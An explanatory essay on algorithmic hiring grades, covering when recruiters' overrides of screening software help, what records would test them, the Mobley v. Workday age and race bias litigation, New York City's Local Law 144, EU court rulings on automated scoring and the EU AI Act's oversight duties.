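For a yes-or-no decision, overriding a tool improves the results only if the recruiter is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. Dell'Acqua's recruiters appear to have done much worse than that with the 85% accurate tool. They followed it 74% of the time and were right 74% of the time, which implies that only about three in ten of their overrides were correct.

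The reason for an override affects how likely it is to be right. If Ortiz's brake certificate is on page two of the résumé and the software missed it, the recruiter is correcting a factual error. Anyone can check the page, and with the certificate counted, the software's own rule would produce a better grade. If the certificate really is missing and the recruiter overrides the grade because they think nine years as a mechanic make up for it, they are changing the weights for one person, which is where Kuncel and colleagues' experts tended to go wrong.

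If the recruiter would make the same exception for every other applicant with long experience and no certificate, the agency should change the requirement and regrade everyone. Otherwise, the recruiter needs to explain what is different about Ortiz.

An impression from a phone call is harder to classify, because it may contain real information but nobody else can check it. Neumann and colleagues describe a way to use such impressions consistently. The recruiter rates every candidate on the same scale, and a formula adds that rating to the other information, using the same weight for every candidate.

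### What records would show whether overrides work?

A log that records only "grade changed from C to A" isn't enough to judge whether the change was wise. The following records would make that possible.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The recruiter's rating before seeing the grade | Shows whether the recruiter really disagreed with the software |
| The original grade, and the criteria and software version behind it | A later rescoring could hide the disagreement |
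| The reason for the override, and where the recruiter found the evidence | Lets a colleague check it and see whether the software already had the information |
| The grades of the other available candidates | Shows whom the recruiter passed over |
| Offers made and declined | Separates a real override from a second choice after a refusal |
| Later results for all hires, measured in the same way | Allows a fair comparison with hires who had high grades |

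The employer should choose in advance which results it will measure. Otherwise a recruiter whose hires leave early can say that the aim was productivity. The people who assess performance should also not know which hires were overrides, since knowing could affect their ratings.

One hire's outcome is weak evidence about whether an override was right. If 60% of people hired with an A succeed, 40% fail without any override. An employer needs to compare success rates across groups of hires, preferably grouped by the reason for the override. Suppose that 70 of 100 people hired because the recruiter found missing evidence succeed, as do 50 of 100 hired on a good impression and 65% of those hired with high grades over the same period. The employer should keep allowing the first kind of override and ask for more evidence before allowing the second. The difference between 70% and 50% is probably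 not due to chance, though the difference between 70% and 65% easily could be.

An employer would need about 360 hires in each group to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points, such as 60% against 70%, but few employers have hundreds of overrides for similar jobs. A smaller employer could have a colleague check the stated evidence in a sample of cases, which would at least show whether recruiters were correcting real mistakes.

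A recruiter's decision to reject someone with an A is much harder to judge than a decision to hire someone with a C, because the employer can see how a hire performs but usually learns nothing more about a rejected candidate. Hoffman and colleagues got around this partly by following applicants whom managers had passed over and later hired. An employer could also pick a few of the rejected A candidates at random and have a second recruiter interview them without knowing the grade or the first decision.

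## If a recruiter sees a grade first, who has made the decision?

Suppose the transit agency's recruiter filters the list for As and Bs, fills every interview slot from that group, and rejects everyone else with one click, including Ortiz, who has a C. The recruiter never opened Ortiz's application. The vendor can truthfully say that its product rejected nobody, but it would be just as fair for Ortiz to say that the C decided the outcome.

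Under US federal law, employers are liable for discriminatory decisions whether a person or a system makes them, according to The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has also barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

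It matters much more for the company that sold the tool, and for rules that cover only automated or largely automated decisions. Under those rules, the same letter grade could count as a decision at one employer and as background information at another, depending on how recruiters use it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening software and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to PPC Land. Workday denies discriminating. In a statement to Fortune (2025), it said its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control of hiring.

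US employment discrimination law applies mainly to employers, so Mobley first had to show that a software vendor could be liable. His original complaint failed on this point in January 2024. That July, Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday is an employment agency and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. But she let him argue that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly handed its software the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. The law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes her concern that companies might otherwise escape liability by giving such tasks to AI.

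Mobley's remaining claims concern disparate impact, so he has to identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. He does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

### Is "low" a recommendation?

Mobley next asked the court to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join his age claim. The proposed group, called a collective, consisted of people who had been "denied employment recommendations". Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone and that the group therefore had no members.

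The argument centred on Candidate Skills Match, a Workday tool that extracts skills from the job posting and the application and compares them. It rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or reports "pending" or "unable to score". In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025), Judge Lin reasoned that software can take part in a decision even if it cannot reject anyone by itself. An applicant marked "low" could therefore count as having been denied a recommendation.

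Under her definition, an applicant belongs to the collective if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday's software rejected the applicant automatically.

Judge Lin did not decide whether "good" and "fair" are also denials, and told the two sides to negotiate a dividing line. HiredScore's letters raise the same problem. A D would almost certainly count as a denial and a C probably would, but a B is harder to classify. In the payroll example, Brandt met every basic qualification and still ranked below Adler. If only an A counts as a recommendation, Brandt was denied a recommendation. Judge Lin also did not explain in the order how to treat "unable to score", which resembles HiredScore's "N/A".

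The order excludes people whom the software screened only on criteria the employer chose. Judge Lin wrote that in that case Workday's product would be no different from a spreadsheet the employer had sorted. HiredScore's newer grading method checks résumés against the employer's written requirements, so Workday could argue that it works like the spreadsheet, and a requirement summary would help that argument. But a language model judges whether "shift lead" counts as supervising mechanics, and Workday's own rule separates an A from a B. No court has ruled on the point. Otherwise, a summary makes little difference under the order, because a C with reasons reaches the employer just as a bare C does.

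At this stage the judge asked only whether the allegations were plausible enough to justify notifying people, and she did not find that Workday's tools discriminate. She didn't need to know how much weight each employer gave the labels, because the alleged harm was having to compete on an unequal footing.

### Adding HiredScore to the case

Workday wanted to limit the collective to people scored by Candidate Skills Match. It argued that HiredScore, which it bought in April 2024, was a separate product on a separate platform. On 29 July 2025, Judge Lin included in the collective applicants whom HiredScore's AI features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. HR Dive reported that Workday had to identify the customers that had switched those features on.

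In a joint letter to the court, the parties said HiredScore's Spotlight feature considers location, education and years of experience, among other things, while Candidate Skills Match focuses on skills. Judge Lin put off deciding how much these differences matter until a later stage, when Workday could ask her to break up the collective.

Two rulings in the summer of 2026 also went mostly against Workday. In June, the judge let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in a hiring decision, whether or not its customer is liable. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that let applicants bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's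 *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations are true.

### Can thousands of applicants sue together?

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs also asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday used a common screening system across its customers, so the court can decide once whether it disadvantages a group. They also argue that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive and complex (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

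Their motion relies heavily on statistics, citing disparities of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for such figures, but they don't show how large the gap is. If a million people from each of two groups applied and about 10% of them advanced, a gap of less than 0.8 percentage points would be 18 standard deviations. With 10,000 people in each group, the gap would have to be about 7.6 points. The figures alone also can't show whether the software or the recruiters caused the disparity.

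In replies filed on 10 November, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It adds that most customers never used Candidate Skills Match, as Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

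Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is less convincing because most applications fail everywhere, so we would expect similar stories whether or not the software is biased. A better test would be whether older applicants fare worse, relative to younger ones, at the 112 employers than at the others.

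The two sides disagree most about whether it matters that some employers rely on the grades more than others. Suppose a tool gives an A to 30% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones. Employers that interview only a third of the A candidates would interview 10% of the younger applicants and 8% of the older ones. Employers that ignore the grades might interview 10% of each. If applications are split evenly between the two groups of employers, the overall rates are 10% and 9%. The plaintiffs can point to that gap, and Workday can respond that the employers that ignored the grades contributed nothing to it. Experiments in which people adopted biased recommendations make it plausible that a biased grade would affect who gets interviewed, but they can't establish what happened at any particular employer.

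By late November 2026, the court had not ruled on either request, and Judge Lin is due to hear both on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually. Other courts may never decide what effect a score had. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions showing that an employer can defeat a claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

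### New York City's test for a tool that assists a decision

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, and whether it applies depends on how an employer uses a score. The law covers software whose simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring. Under the city's rules, this means that an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

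| What the recruiter does | Does the tool substantially assist the decision? |
|---|---|
| Rejects everyone with a C or D, considering nothing else | Yes, because the grade is the only factor |
| Gives the grade 40% of the weight and two other factors 30% each | Yes, because the grade has the most weight |
| Likes a résumé but rejects the candidate because of a D | Yes, because the grade overrules the recruiter's own conclusion |
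| Gives the grade, the résumé and a phone call equal weight | Probably not |
| Reads the As first and stops when the interview slots are full | Unclear |

The last row describes an ordinary way of using these tools. The recruiter could fairly say that, for the candidates whose résumés they read, the grade set only the reading order and the résumés determined who got an interview. For everyone else, the employer used only the grade.

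An employer covered by the law must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before using it, publish a summary, and notify candidates who live in the city. Fines can reach $1,500 a day per violation, but enforcement has been weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found only one. The required tests compare results by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age, so a tool could pass and still have the effect on older applicants that Mobley alleges.

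Dayforce hides grades for candidates whose city or ZIP code places them in New York City, showing an "R" for "Restricted" instead. Its guide says only that this is to comply with the city's legal requirements. Dayforce probably reasons that a recruiter can't give weight to a grade they never see, so the employer doesn't need an audit or notices for those candidates.

Hiding the letter could itself put city residents at a disadvantage. Dayforce lets recruiters filter candidates by grade, and a filter for As would presumably leave out everyone marked "R" in place of a grade. Under the city's guidance, the job's location also matters, so a New Jersey resident applying for an office job in Manhattan might get a grade that the law covers.

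Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to explain individual results, so a letter grade needs no accompanying explanation. Employers must still tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Adding a requirement summary wouldn't exempt a tool from the law. The summary may itself be a simplified output, since the city's rules list assigning a skill to a candidate as an example of one.

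### When does a score become a decision in Europe?

In a case about credit scoring, the European Court of Justice considered an argument much like Workday's. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that its customers made the decisions.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but they can then usually ask for human review. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score was itself such a decision if another party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused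 a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor.

The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it either because it had never seen the calculation.

The same reasoning could well apply to hiring, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of automated decision-making. If recruiters almost never open applications graded D, they seem to draw strongly on the grade. If they interview one C candidate in three, it is much less clear whether they do, because the court set no threshold. The employer may be the one that has to comply, because a hiring vendor often processes applications on the employer's instructions, whereas SCHUFA ran its own scoring business.

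Showing a requirement summary beside the letter grade would not settle who made the decision. Recruiters rely less on the grade if they use the summary to check résumés and change the outcome when the software is wrong, but they may rely on it as much as before if they read the summary and agree every time.

### What does a meaningful explanation have to contain?

In another credit-scoring case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, and the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

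The European Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain, concisely and clearly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to a court or regulator, which weighs both sides' interests.

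SCHUFA was about when a score counts as a decision, and Dun & Bradstreet Austria was about what the person can then find out. Ortiz would therefore probably have to show first that the agency drew strongly on the C grade.

A letter alone would not meet this standard, because it gives the result without the procedure. A requirement summary comes closer, especially if it includes the fact that Ortiz would have received at least a B with a brake certificate. But Ortiz would have to receive the summary, and HiredScore shows its list to recruiters. The summary would also have to be faithful to how the grade was produced, since the court asked for the principles *actually applied*. That is harder to ensure with whole-résumé grading than with checklist grading. The court has not yet decided whether a rationale written by a language model would be enough.

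### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act classifies software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. It exempts some tools that only prepare for a human decision, but not those that profile people. Grading applicants by their work history would normally count as profiling. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for such software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

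From then on, vendors will have to design these tools so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it. Employers will have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell applicants that the system is in use.

A requirement summary should make compliance easier than a letter alone, because it helps the recruiter interpret the grade. It is unclear whether the summary would be enough, since in some experiments explanations increased agreement without improving decisions. An override button also provides little oversight if the recruiter has 250 applications and no time to open the ones graded C.

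Vendors will also have to tell employers how accurate their tools are. It is not yet clear whether they could report only how often the software reads résumés correctly, or would also have to report how well its grades predict job performance.

The Act also gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation from the employer if the employer based its decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affected them. Because the right applies only to high-risk systems, in practice it presumably starts in December 2027 too. The employer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, and a letter grade explains neither. Ortiz could learn from a requirement summary that the software found no brake certificate, but not what the recruiter did with the C. A complete explanation would have to include that nobody at the agency opened the application.
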